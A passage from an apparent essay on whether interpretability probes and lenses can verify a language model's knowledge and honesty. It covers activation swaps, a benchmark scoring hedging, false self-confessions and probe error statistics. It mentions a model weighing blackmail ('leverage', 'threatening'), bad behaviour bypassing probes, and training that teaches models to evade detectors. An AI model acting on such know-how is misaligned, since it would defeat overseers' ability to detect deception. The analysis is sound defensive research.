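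A successful swap shows that a representation can control an answer, but it doesn't establish v ⇔ K_i φ. In the dining cryptographers example, turning over the hidden coin produced another run that the protocol allowed. But the model might never compute an edited activation by itself, so we learn what the network would do in that state, but not whether the state occurs in any run.

The lens also misses information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage set in the past and asked it either to predict the next word or to say when the events took place. The model predicted a suitable past-tense word, although "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked about the time instead, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. So a fact can affect the output without appearing in the lens, and whether it appears depends on what the model is asked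 to do. Gurnee and colleagues say that strategic reasoning need not pass through these directions, and that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass them.

The lens also produces a list of words, whereas the φ in K_i φ must be a statement. Before the model replies to the blackmail scenario, the list includes "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". We can't tell from the list whether the model is planning these things, rejecting them or recognising the kind of story it is in.

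### Scoring only what the model says

Another approach ignores the internal state and scores only the model's answers. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, put 3,000 questions to 14 models. The questions were about invented people and things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and documents with the answer blanked out. A model scored well if it declined to answer or hedged, avoided confident falsehoods, and reported suitable confidence when it did answer. Combined scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

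Şenol and colleagues call this epistemic honesty but make no claim about a model's internal state. They classify questions by whether the answer should be available to the model, which for obscure facts is only an expectation. The models answered 23.6 per cent of the obscure-fact questions correctly and without hedging. A model that knew such an answer but said "I don't know" would break both rules for assertions, yet it would score higher for restraint than if it had answered.

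Asking a model about itself can also produce false answers. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training to the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, which has no known secret objective. Four of its answers were false confessions, including one that it had a hidden objective.

### What 3,000 correct readings would prove

Imagine a probe much better than any of these. We test it on 3,000 independent samples with perfect labels, and it makes no errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

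(1 − p)^3000

This falls below 5 per cent when p is above about 0.001, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. That still allows about 1,000 wrong readings a day for a system that gives a million daily answers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million samples without an error.

If v differs from K_i φ in one run out of 10,000, a test on 3,000 random runs has a 74 per cent chance of missing the difference. A model checker that checks the whole model always finds it.

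The 0.1 per cent limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. Adding the word "not" reduced the early truth probes to guessing, and a different kind of lie did the same to the Apollo probe. An attacker could search for inputs on which the probe fails, and training that rewards a model for escaping detection could also find them. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, so their results may be optimistic.

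Perfect labels are the less realistic part of the example. As the filmed dinner showed, we can't tell from one run whether an agent knows φ. For a protocol, we could compute the correct label for each sampled run from the specification, but for a language model, the labels come from a prompt, how it was trained, or its written reasoning. When a probe disagrees with such a label, either could be wrong.

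### Is there a stable state to read?

The best evidence comes from the swap experiments. Changing a small, identifiable part of the activations changed what the model reported in many categories, while changing the much larger remainder had little effect. The oracle experiments also show that some of this information stays readable after further training, even when a model has learned to hide it. Cooney and colleagues compared 31 models and found that all their detectors worked better on prompted lies in more capable models. They take this as some evidence that models' representations of their own honesty become easier to read as capability grows.

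The evidence against a stable internal state comes mostly from changes of setting. The same probe can work on one kind of lie and fail on another, and what the lens shows depends on the question. The tools might be causing these failures, since a probe that reads one layer could miss a stable state spread over several. The swaps also concern which concept a model is about to name, whereas honesty requires a representation of whether the model takes a statement to be true. Nobody has found such a representation that works for every subject and context, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have one.

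Results from Karvonen and colleagues' invented biographies suggest that better tools may not always be enough. Models trained on the biographies answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions. A probe that reported "the model knows this person's favourite food" would be right about the open-ended question but wrong about the yes-or-no version.
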